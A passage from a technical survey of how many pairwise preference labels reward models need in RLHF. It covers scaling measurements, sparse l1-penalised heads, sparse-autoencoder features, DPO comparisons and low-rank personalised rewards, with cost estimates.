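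A frozen feature map gives a fairer test of the theorem. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained linear heads on the 4,096 features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons for each head. At that size, the classical rate predicts an error of between 0.4 and 1.6, at least 40 times the target in the table. The best head still ranked 82% of test pairs correctly. The test labels came from a Skywork reward model and may be more consistent than human labels, so this figure isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4%.

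### Why ranking can need fewer labels

To rank two responses correctly, a reward model only has to get the sign of their score difference right. The ranking is correct whenever the error in the model's estimate of that difference is smaller than the true difference, which Pukdee and colleagues call the *margin*.

Suppose a reward model's errors in the predicted margin are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.25. The model will then misrank about 34% of pairs with a margin of 0.2, 2% of pairs with a margin of 1, and almost none with a margin of 2. Annotators split nearly evenly on the pairs it often misranks, and choosing the wrong response from such a pair loses little reward.

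Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. For any threshold $k>0$,

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\big(|\text{margin}|\ge k\big)-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{k^2}.$$

If 80% of test pairs have a margin of at least 2 and the squared error is 0.25, accuracy is at least $0.80-0.0625$, or about 74%. Actual accuracy will usually be higher, because the bound counts every pair with a smaller margin as misranked.

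In a simulation with 16 items, two reward functions ranked the items in the same order. One had uneven gaps between scores, and the other had equal gaps, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. With few labels, the one with equal gaps was much easier to learn, but its advantage shrank as the number of labels grew.

This guarantee bounds the squared error on test pairs, whereas the classical rate applies to the pairs that annotators labelled. The two are linked by *connectivity*, which is based on how much two candidate reward functions disagree. It is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of candidates, of their average squared disagreement about the labelled pairs to the variance of their disagreement on test responses. The bound on the test error is inversely proportional to connectivity. If test responses differ in length but the two responses in each labelled pair do not, two reward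 functions that differ only in how they treat length will agree on every labelled pair, so connectivity is zero and more labels of the same kind will not help.

For separate items without shared features, connectivity depends on which items annotators compare. Suppose annotators compare ten responses of about equal quality, using either all 45 pairs or only neighbours in a chain. With the same number of labels, the large-sample formula predicts that the squared error in the scores will be 3.7 times as large for the chain. Shah and colleagues tested five ways of choosing pairs on Mechanical Turk, where workers judged areas, ages and distances. Comparing all pairs did best and the chain did worst.

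Pukdee and colleagues also computed both quantities for real data. They trained heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity ($\times10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

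With the same features and the same number of labels, accuracy varied by eight points. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had low connectivity and emphasise safety, while the test pairs are general requests. SHP had the highest connectivity but the smallest margins. Four datasets are too few to separate the two effects, and they also differ in who labelled them and how. But labels on the wrong kind of prompt are worth less to a buyer, even at the same price and quality.

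Widening the margins can reduce connectivity. Developers often build a pair by sampling $N$ responses, picking the best and setting it against one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger $N$ widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the chosen responses all come from the top of the range. They recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main constraint. This advice assumes that finding the best response costs little. If people have to compare responses two at a time, finding the best of eight takes seven comparisons.

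Coverage matters for the policy too. Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in true reward can shrink as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. This requires that the comparisons cover the kinds of response the best policy would give, and that training lowers the scores of responses the comparisons barely cover. They also construct an example with four possible responses in which, without that adjustment, the policy that maximizes the fitted scores falls short by at least 0.1 of reward on average, regardless of the number of labels.

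### Measured curves

Experiments with language models show steady but slow gains from more labels. In 2022 Bai, Jones and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to the accuracy of their reward models on comparisons of helpfulness:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

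where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. Making the model 4.4 times larger has the same effect. Going from 80,000 to 160,000 labels at \$0.50 each would therefore cost \$40,000 for one point, and the next point would cost \$80,000. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because disagreement between annotators limits accuracy. It also failed to carry over to a dataset of text summaries, where the curves looked quite different.

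*WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences taken from public forums, and found that test loss falls as a power law in the amount of data. Starting from one of these models improved results on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. Forum preferences cost almost nothing to label, so training on them first may be a cheap way to improve the features before buying labels.

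Improving a reward model does not always improve the policy by as much. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models, mostly on a mix of chat, mathematics and code. More reward-model data improved best-of-$N$ selection, in which the reward model picks one of $N$ responses, and new prompts helped more than extra responses to the same prompts. Policies trained with reinforcement learning gained only part of this improvement. Their performance rose quickly at first, but further training data added little. The paper concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pre-training.

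Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, overstate that paper's finding when they cite it as evidence that even a large increase in preference data brings only insignificant gains. The plateau occurred with more data for training the policy, which consists of prompts without human labels, while more data for the reward model did help. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% and 50%, but this result also concerned prompts.

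*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of reward against label count. It replaced the annotators with a reward model of 70 billion parameters, and fully trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's labels. It then used each smaller model for best-of-$N$ selection on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest reward reached, as scored by the large model.

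This peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the smallest model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt n$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is too close to $\sqrt{\log n}$ to tell which fits better. The pattern held, with a slightly worse fit, when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

At \$0.50 a label, going from 600 to 6,000 labels costs \$2,700. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 costs \$135,000 and, on the $\sqrt{\log n}$ curve, brings about four-fifths as much gain.

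Their explanation assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Then $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses, and the best of $m$ draws lies about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. The gain can therefore grow no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, even with perfect labels. A linear reward model is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that responses share features and a label on one pair carries over to others. The classical rate also describes the error in the scores, while this curve describes the reward gained by using the scores to choose responses, so the two results do not contradict each other.

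The same analysis limits how far a policy should drift from its starting point. If the KL divergence between the two is $K$, the gain cannot exceed $s\sqrt{2K}$, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels. A team with few labels should stop optimising sooner, because a policy that drifts further will mostly exploit the reward model's mistakes.

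Their label counts need careful interpretation because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A team buying human labels would normally spread them over many more prompts, and might do better with the same number of labels, given Hou and colleagues' finding about new prompts. The researchers also drew all the responses in advance from one fixed model. Asghari and colleagues, who also simulated the annotators, matched the result of 200,000 labels collected that way with fewer than 20,000 collected during training, so the slope of the curve depends partly on when the team collects its labels.

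## Fitting the reward model when few features matter

Yao and colleagues argue that people's preferences usually depend on a few features out of thousands. Their example is someone choosing a smartphone, who may care about the price, the camera and the interface, but not about where the phone was made. If they are right, most of the $d$ weights in a reward model's linear head should be zero, and a method that exploits this could need far fewer labels than the classical rate of $d/n$ implies.

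### The sparse model

Yao and colleagues keep the linear head and the Bradley-Terry model and add one assumption: at most $k$ of the true weights differ from zero. Such a weight vector is called *$k$-sparse*. The team does not know which features matter, and need not know how many. Under this assumption the minimax error is of the order

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, has $d=2{,}048$ features in its last layer. If only $k=100$ of them affect the reward, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 302, so the rate is $302/n$ instead of the classical $2{,}048/n$. If the team already knew which 100 features mattered, the rate would be $100/n$, so having to find them roughly triples the number of labels needed.

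The logarithm comes from the number of possible sets of features. There are about $10^{172}$ ways to choose 100 features out of 2,048, and identifying one of them takes about 570 bits. A label carries at most one bit, so if every set is equally likely, no method can reliably identify the right features from fewer than about 570 labels.

The proof of the lower bound resembles the switch argument for the classical rate, except that only $k$ switches are on at a time, so the number of clearly different settings grows exponentially with $k\log(d/k)$ instead of $d$. The result is limited because the proof builds weight vectors that are sparse along the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, and these eigenvectors match the original features only if the features are uncorrelated. But the same rate is well established for sparse linear regression, so the rate is very likely right for well-behaved features.

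### Searching every set of features

The obvious method is to try every set of $k$ features, fit the weights by maximum likelihood on each, and keep the set that fits best. This is the *$\ell_0$-constrained estimator*, named after the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts the non-zero weights in a vector. Yao and colleagues prove that it attains the minimax rate. With any single set of $k$ features, the error is of order $k/n$, as in a small regression. The logarithm in the rate comes from choosing among many sets, because a wrong set may fit the labels well by chance.

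Nobody can run the $\ell_0$ estimator on a real reward model, because it would take $10^{172}$ separate fits. Even choosing 10 features out of 100 takes about 17 trillion fits. The estimator is therefore a benchmark for methods that are practical to run.

### The l1 penalty

The practical alternative adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\theta_j|.$$

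Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the weight on the drift penalty in the RLHF objective. In ordinary regression, this method is called the lasso. The problem is convex, so standard software can find its minimum. The team does not have to specify $k$.

The penalty sets weights to exactly zero because it pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones. If the features are uncorrelated, each has an average squared difference of 1, and the comparisons are nearly even, the loss has a curvature of $1/4$ along each weight. A penalty of $\beta=0.05$ then moves each maximum-likelihood weight towards zero by $0.05/0.25=0.2$, or to exactly zero if the weight is smaller than that. A weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0. Shrinking the large weight is undesirable. Refitting the nonzero weights without a penalty removes the shrinkage but can bring back some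 of the noise.

Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for this estimator. The weaker one, called the *slow rate*, makes no assumption about how the features are correlated and gives an error of the order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The stronger one, the *fast rate*, is of the order $k\log d/n$, close to the minimax rate, but it requires the *restricted eigenvalue condition*:

$$\Delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\Delta\;\ge\;\tfrac12\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

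for every change $\Delta$ in the weights that is concentrated on $k$ or fewer features, meaning that the absolute changes on all other features add up to at most three times those on the chosen ones. In words, no change of this kind may leave the scores on the labelled pairs almost the same.

The condition fails when features duplicate each other. If a response's character count is always proportional to its word count, raising one weight and lowering the other by a matching amount changes no score, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which feature matters. Features in a language model's last layer are often correlated, so the condition may not hold.

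The published proof of the fast rate uses an even stricter assumption, that every entry of the Gram matrix is within $1/(32k)$ of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. For $k=100$, this means no two features may have a correlation above about 0.0003. Even independent features typically have chance correlations of about $1/\sqrt n$, so bringing a typical pair below that limit would take about 10 million comparisons. Results for ordinary regression suggest that the restricted eigenvalue condition is enough, but it is still demanding.

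The table compares the rates for $d=2{,}048$ and $k=100$, with all constants set to 1.

| Method | Rate | Labels for an error of 0.1 | Labels for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | $d/n$ | 20,500 | 205,000 |
| $\ell_0$ estimator | $k\log(d/k)/n$ | 3,000 | 30,200 |
| $\ell_1$, fast rate | $k\log d/n$ | 7,600 | 76,200 |
| $\ell_1$, slow rate | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 76,200 | 7.6 million |

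With $k\log d\approx762$, the fast rate needs a little over a third of the labels that maximum likelihood needs. The slow rate is better than maximum likelihood only below about 5,500 labels, where both errors are above 0.37. The saving also disappears when $k$ reaches 269, or 13% of the features, because $k\log d$ then reaches 2,048, the total number of features.

### Bounds with their constants

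The full bounds include constants that are too large for budgeting. For the $\ell_0$ estimator, Yao and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{24\,\omega^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{k\log(d/k)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level of the annotators, $\omega$ limits how strongly a single label can influence the weights, and $\gamma$ is half the smallest curvature a label contributes. If $\sigma=1$ and no score difference exceeds 1, then $\omega=0.73$ and $\gamma=0.10$, so the constant $24\omega^2/\gamma^2$ is about 1,280. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 with 100 relevant features would then take about 3.9 million labels, or nearly \$2 million at \$0.50 each.

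For the same case, the argument behind the classical upper bound guarantees an average error of 0.1 with about 530,000 labels, without assuming sparsity. A team that took the two upper bounds literally would ignore sparsity. The lower bound is just as loose in the other direction, with a constant below 0.01. The theorems show how the number of labels grows with $d$ and $k$, but a team can't use them to set a budget.

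The large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a better idea of how many labels could be saved. When comparisons are nearly even, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about $4\times100/0.1=4{,}000$ labels if the team knows which 100 features matter, and about 82,000 if it fits all 2,048 without a penalty. A good sparse method should need a number between these.

### Setting the penalty

Both guarantees for the $\ell_1$ estimator use a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty must be larger than the random slopes of the loss at the true weights, or noise pushes irrelevant weights away from zero. These slopes also cause the error in the classical rate. For a feature with an average squared difference of 1, the slope's standard deviation is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The largest of 2,048 such slopes is usually below four standard deviations, or $2/\sqrt n$, so a penalty of about that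 size removes nearly all the noise.

Yao and colleagues checked the rule in a simulation with 100 features and between 10 and 100,000 comparisons. They searched for the best penalty at each number of comparisons, and these penalties followed a line with the predicted slope of $-0.5$ on a logarithmic plot. The penalty should therefore halve each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

The multiplier in this rule has to be chosen separately. The experiments with features from Llama-3.2-1B used $\beta=0.5/\sqrt n$, which is 0.018 for 800 labels and 0.009 for 3,200. The right multiplier depends on the scale of the features, so 0.5 may not suit another model. A team can first rescale the features to have the same spread, because the penalty otherwise favours features with large values. It can then try several multipliers, measure accuracy on comparisons held back from training, and keep the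 most accurate one as more labels arrive. Each fit takes little computation when the feature map is frozen, so the search costs almost nothing compared with the labels.

### Experiments with the l1 penalty

In the simulations, the true weights were sparse by construction, and the $\ell_1$ estimator had lower error than maximum likelihood. Its advantage was largest when few features mattered and when labels were scarce.

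Yao and colleagues ran a harder test on real preferences, using rm-static, a set of 76,300 comparisons between machine-written responses, and SHP, which contains human-written answers from online forums. They froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights of the head. The untuned $\ell_1$ penalty raised accuracy by at least 3 percentage points, and the penalised head was better at every sample size on both datasets. The gain is unsurprising, because an unpenalised head with 2,048 weights can fit even the mistaken labels in a sample of 800.

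They also trained whole networks, with the penalty still applied only to the last layer.

| Model | rm-static: no penalty | rm-static: $\ell_1$ | SHP: no penalty | SHP: $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points are probably a little too high, because each $\ell_1$ figure is the best result from 13 penalty strengths, chosen by the same accuracy that the table reports. A curve fitted through all the trials on rm-static gives a more cautious estimate of 0.9 points for each of the two smaller models.

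A gain of 0.9 points is small but may be worth having. A team would need about 80% more labels to get the same improvement, according to a formula that Bai, Jones and colleagues fitted to their own reward models. This estimate is rough because their models and data were different. Adding a penalty costs nothing, while the extra labels for a dataset of this size would cost about \$30,000 at \$0.50 each.

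### Ridge penalties and early stopping

Like an $\ell_1$ penalty, the squared-length penalty behind the effective dimension can stop a reward model from fitting noise. Statisticians call it a *ridge* penalty, and neural network developers usually call it weight decay. It shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, so weights of 0.5 and 0.1 might become 0.25 and 0.05, and none becomes exactly zero. It can reduce the number of labels needed whether or not the true weights are sparse.

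A calculation with 2,048 uncorrelated features, 8,192 labels and nearly even comparisons shows the difference. The true weight vector has length 1, so a model with all its weights at zero has an error of 1. In one case 100 features matter equally, and in the other all 2,048 do. Each penalty is set to its best possible strength.

| Method | Error if 100 features matter | Error if all 2,048 matter |
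|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, 8,192 labels produce a head no better than one with all its weights at zero. Ridge halves the error whether or not the weights are sparse, because its penalty depends only on the total length of the weight vector. The $\ell_1$ penalty is much better than ridge if the weights are sparse and clearly worse if they are not. A team that doesn't know whether its weights are sparse should try both penalties.

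*Early stopping* means ending training before the model fully fits the labels, and it behaves much like ridge. Gradient descent from zero first learns the directions in which the loss curves most. After $t$ small steps of size $\eta$, it has recovered about $1-e^{-\eta t h}$ of the weight in a direction with curvature $h$, while ridge with strength $\lambda$ recovers $h/(h+\lambda)$. If $\eta t=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, early stopping recovers nearly 100% of the weight where the curvature is 1 and 9.5% where it is 0.01, compared with 91% and 9.1% for ridge.

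Yao and colleagues did not compare the $\ell_1$ penalty with a tuned ridge penalty. They trained all their language models with a weight decay of 0.1, but at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ this is probably too weak to matter. With the usual form of weight decay, each update shrinks the weights by one part in a million, so the roughly 4,800 updates in one pass over rm-static shrink them by about half a percent in total.

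Early stopping, by contrast, may have had a strong effect. Training made only one pass through the data, so 800 labels at 16 comparisons per update gave just 50 updates. The unpenalised head may therefore have been underfitted rather than overfitted, which would make the gain of 3 points harder to interpret. A fairer test would train the frozen-feature heads to convergence and tune both penalties on held-out comparisons. The current experiments show that an $\ell_1$ penalty was better than no penalty, but not that sparsity was the reason.

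### Are preferences sparse in a language model's features?

Whether a weight vector is sparse depends on the coordinates. Suppose the reward depends on one feature and ignores another, so the weights are $(1,0)$. Rotating the two features by 45 degrees loses no information about the responses, but the weights become about $(0.71,0.71)$, so both features now matter. This rotation changes the predictions of a model fitted with an $\ell_1$ penalty but not those of one fitted with ridge.

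A smartphone's price is a natural feature, but there is little reason to expect a single number in a language model's last layer to correspond to honesty or politeness. So a preference that depends on three human concepts could easily involve hundreds of these numbers.

In the frozen-feature experiments of Yao and colleagues, the number of weights that remained nonzero under the penalty rose with the number of labels, which also casts doubt on exact sparsity.

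| Dataset | Weights kept with 800 labels | Weights kept with 3,200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| rm-static | 4.5% (about 92) | 7.5% (about 154) |
| SHP | 4.2% (about 86) | 7.2% (about 147) |

If exactly 100 features mattered, the number of selected features should level off near 100. The penalty fell at the same rate as the noise, so the number of irrelevant features selected by chance should have stayed roughly constant. More likely, many features have small effects, and more of them become detectable as labels accumulate.

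The penalty can still help, because ignoring small effects is sensible when there are too few labels to estimate them. But $k$ then grows with the budget, so the saving shrinks. If the share of weights that the penalty keeps continued to rise at the same pace, it would reach about 24% on the full rm-static dataset, well above the 13% at which $k\log d$ equals $d$. Two sample sizes are too few to trust that projection, but the method is probably most useful for teams with hundreds or a few thousand labels.

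Training the whole network creates a different problem, because the network can reduce the $\ell_1$ penalty without changing any prediction. The score is the product of weights and features, so if the network doubles a feature and halves its weight, the score stays the same but the penalty on that weight falls by half. In principle, the network could build the entire reward into one feature, making $k=1$. It would then have to learn that feature from the labels, and the sparse theory, which takes the features as fixed, gives no estimate of how many labels that requires. The gain of 0.9 points with full training is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence for the theory.

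### Features from sparse autoencoders

If the coordinates are the problem, a team can look for better ones with a *sparse autoencoder*. This small network rewrites a language model's hidden numbers as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text, and learns to reconstruct the original numbers from that list. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as computer code or insults. Training the autoencoder requires text but no preference labels.

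The $\ell_1$ penalty works well even with a long list of features. Going from 4,096 features to 65,536 multiplies the classical rate by 16, but it raises $\log d$ by only a third, from 8.3 to 11.1. Under the fast rate, the longer list therefore reduces the number of labels needed if it cuts the number of relevant features by more than a quarter.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text and put a linear head on its features. They then trained the head and the language-model layers below the autoencoder on 80,000 comparisons. Their best model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, against 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced the trained autoencoder. The head gave negative weights to features for offensive language and for advice on committing crimes.

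That five-point difference shows that the autoencoder's features contain useful structure, but the main experiments did not vary the number of labels. The sparsity also differs from that in the theory, which counts non-zero weights. Here, each response activates only a small share of the features, but the head can give every feature a non-zero weight. A natural next experiment would be to add an $\ell_1$ penalty to this head.

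Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 labelled comparisons per task in *SparseRM*. For each autoencoder feature, they counted how often it was active in preferred and in rejected responses. They kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. The reward model measures how far a response's hidden numbers point in the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small network turns the results into a score. The table shows test accuracy with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for different inputs to the small network.

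| Input | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden numbers | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Autoencoder features directly | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Selecting directions by their link to preferences beat choosing them at random by 1.4 to 2.9 points. It did not beat using all the hidden numbers, even with only 1,000 labels, where the sparse theory predicts the largest advantage. Random directions also did surprisingly well, as they would if the relevant information were spread over many hidden numbers, because almost any large sample of directions would then capture most of it. The safety and truthfulness tasks may be too easy to separate the methods, since accuracies were above 90%.

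The selected directions did help when the researchers used the reward model to filter comparisons for DPO. The trained policies scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than with a reward model that used all the hidden numbers. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this to a change in the data. The policy's own responses differ from those in the labelled comparisons, but less so along the selected directions. The gains are small, but they are a plausible benefit of dropping features that happened to predict the labels in one dataset.

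Freezing the features may matter more than choosing among them. On TruthfulQA, the policy scored 62.5 when trained with a standard reward model, which fine-tunes the language model on the same 1,000 labels. It scored 64.9 with a reward head on all of the frozen model's hidden activations and 65.2 with a head on only the selected directions, so most of the gain came without the autoencoder.

A team can also use autoencoder features to correct a reward model without buying labels. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that generates pairs of responses differing only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and switches them off when the reward model scores a response. The method suits biases the team already knows about, such as higher scores for responses with bullet points.

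In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) object that an autoencoder learns its features separately from the reward, so the features may not be relevant to preferences. They also object that the weights on these features are usually the same for every prompt, even though people may want brevity in a recipe and detail in legal advice. They instead use several linear heads and a *router*, a small network that sets the weight of each head based on the prompt. A penalty pushes the router to rely on one head at a time.

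On SHP, this sparse version predicted 70.2% of preferences correctly, compared with 72.9% for the same design without the penalty and 70.7% for a single head. But it adapted better to new preferences when the researchers updated only the router. With 50 examples, its accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 without the penalty. Training the heads still took a large set of ordinary comparisons, so the method saves labels only in each later adaptation.

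### Why DPO may not benefit from sparsity

Sparsity may be a reason to train a separate reward model instead of using DPO, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two approaches can need different numbers of labels even if both can represent the right answer.

The two methods do not differ if the policy chooses a whole response at once, because the reward and the best policy then depend on the same weights. If those weights are sparse, both methods can exploit the sparsity. But language models write one token at a time, and the best probability for an early token depends on what is likely to follow it.

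Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and neither earns any reward itself. One particular second token earns a reward of 2, and all others earn nothing. The reference model produces the rewarded token half the time after A and a tenth of the time after B. A reward model only has to learn that the second token is worth 2. The best policy also has to favour A. With a KL price of 1, it must raise the log-probability of A relative to B by

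$$\log\frac{0.5e^2+0.5}{0.1e^2+0.9}\approx0.94.$$

This number depends on the reward and on the reference model's behavior, which may involve every feature. A sparse reward can therefore require a policy with dense weights, and DPO has to learn those weights from the same labels.

Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward model's error can fall as $k\log d/n$ with the $\ell_0$ estimator or $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ with the $\ell_1$ penalty, while no estimator of the DPO policy can achieve an error below the order of $d/n$. The proof treats the second token's weights as known and does not extend directly to three or more tokens, although the researchers expect the same effect there.

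The lower limit for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, which is about 4 million labels for 2,048 features. Ignoring constants, DPO's limit at that size is $d/n$, or about 0.0005, while the guarantee for the $\ell_1$ penalty with $k=100$ is weaker, at about 0.013. Only the $\ell_0$ estimator, with a guarantee of about 0.0002, has a proven advantage over DPO, but it is computationally impractical. The theorem therefore does not establish that an $\ell_1$-penalised reward model beats DPO, though it may well do so in practice.

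Shi and colleagues also compared the two approaches on PKU-SafeRLHF, using GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The separate reward model predicted preferences better than the reward implied by the DPO policy, and the gap grew as the number of comparisons fell. This supports training a separate reward model when labels are scarce. However, they did not measure or vary sparsity in this experiment, so something other than sparsity could explain the gap.

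When the researchers froze all of the reward model except the head and the last block of layers, it could not represent the true reward well, and DPO produced a better policy. A sparse head on frozen features is even more restricted. It reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the weights, but if the features do not capture what people care about, more labels will not correct the resulting error.

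## Sharing data across annotators with low-rank models

The label counts so far are for annotators who share one reward function and disagree only because of noise. If people want different things, a single reward model needs more labels and still suits some of them badly. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer brief answers and 20% prefer detailed ones, equally strongly. The minority's labels cancel part of the majority's, which shrinks the average label to $2\times0.8-1=0.6$ times its size under full agreement. As with annotators' mistakes, the team then needs about $1/0.6^2\approx2.8$ times as many labels to learn what the majority wants.

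Fitting a separate reward model for each person would capture the differences between people, but one person's labels would not help fit anyone else's model. With 4,096 features, the models for 1,000 people would have about 4.1 million weights in total.

A *low-rank model* assumes that each person's reward function is a mixture of a few shared ones. With five shared functions, the team estimates $5\times4{,}096=20{,}480$ weights for the functions and five mixing weights for each person, or 25,480 numbers for 1,000 people. Every label helps estimate the shared functions. Unlike sparsity, this assumption allows every feature to matter.

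### Predicting tastes from annotators' attributes

In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu describe each annotator by a list of attributes $u$, such as age and education, and let these interact with the features of the response:

$$r(u,x,y)=u^{\top}\Theta\,\phi(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,(a_k^{\top}u)\,(b_k^{\top}\phi(x,y)).$$

The matrix $\Theta$ has one weight for each attribute-feature pair. The second form holds when $\Theta$ has rank $K$. Each term multiplies one summary of the person by one summary of the response, and $s_k$ sets the term's importance.

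In one of the paper's examples, a scientifically minded adult and a five-year-old both ask "What is a star?" Suppose a single term is enough, with $s_1=1$. The summary of the person is 1 for the adult and $-1$ for the child, and the summary of the response measures how technical it is. An answer about plasma and gravity scores 2, and "a giant glowing ball" scores 0. The adult then prefers the technical answer with probability 0.88, and the child prefers it with probability 0.12. A label from either person helps the model learn which responses are technical and so improves its predictions for both.

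With 50 attributes, 4,096 features and rank 5, the model has $(50+4{,}096)\times5-25=20{,}705$ free parameters, compared with $50\times4{,}096=204{,}800$ for the full matrix. The formula subtracts 25 because different sets of components can produce the same matrix. The table uses the earlier rule of thumb that the error is four times the number of parameters divided by the number of labels.

| Model | Parameters | Labels for an error of 0.1 | Cost at \$0.50 |
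|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function for everyone | 4,096 | 164,000 | \$82,000 |
| Attributes, rank 5 | 20,705 | 828,000 | \$414,000 |
| Attributes, full matrix | 204,800 | 8.2 million | \$4.1 million |

A low-rank model needs 90% fewer labels than the full matrix, but still five times as many as a single reward function. The extra labels are worth collecting only if the differences between people matter for the product.

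Lee and colleagues prove a matching result for the policy. Its shortfall in reward shrinks as $\sqrt{(d_u+d)K/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{d_u d/n}$, where $d_u$ is the number of attributes. Their algorithm alternates between improving the summaries of people and those of responses. It can settle on a wrong answer if it starts too far from the truth, so the proof assumes a good starting estimate. In the experiments, they got the starting estimate by fitting the full matrix without the rank constraint. That estimate is poor when labels are scarce, which is when a team most needs to save labels.

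The simulations used 20 attributes, 29 features and between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. At rank 1, where 48 parameters replace 580, the policy's shortfall was close to zero. At rank 5, with 220 parameters, the method still outperformed methods without the rank constraint, but by a smaller margin. Another test used real responses from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score the answers of eight language models, but the annotators and their low-rank preferences were again simulated. The experiments therefore support the method when preferences are low-rank, but provide no evidence that human preferences are.

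Attributes are useful when the annotators differ from the intended users. If college students supply most of the labels for a model meant for small children, a team can put the children's average attributes into the formula to estimate their average reward. This works only if the attributes predict taste and vary enough among the annotators to show how. The formula always gives the same scores to two people with the same recorded attributes.

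### LoRe, step by step

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use no attributes and infer each person's tastes from that person's labels. Their model has $K$ *basis rewards*, and person $i$ has a weight for each:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}R_k(x,y),\qquad w_{ik}\ge0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}=1.$$

In the experiments, each basis reward is a linear head on 4,096 frozen features from an existing reward model.

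The team collects labels from many people and records who gave each one. It then fits the basis rewards and everyone's weights together by minimising the usual logistic loss. It averages the loss within each person first, so someone who gave 200 labels counts no more than someone who gave 20. To choose $K$, Bose and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 and kept the one that best predicted held-out labels. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a similar method but chooses $K$ by finding the point where further basis rewards stop explaining much of the variation between people.

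When a new person arrives, the team freezes the basis rewards and fits only that person's $K$ weights. Suppose one basis reward favours brevity and the other detail, and the new person puts weight $w$ on brevity and $1-w$ on detail. A short answer beats a long one by 2 points on the first reward and loses by 1 on the second. The person's own score difference is then

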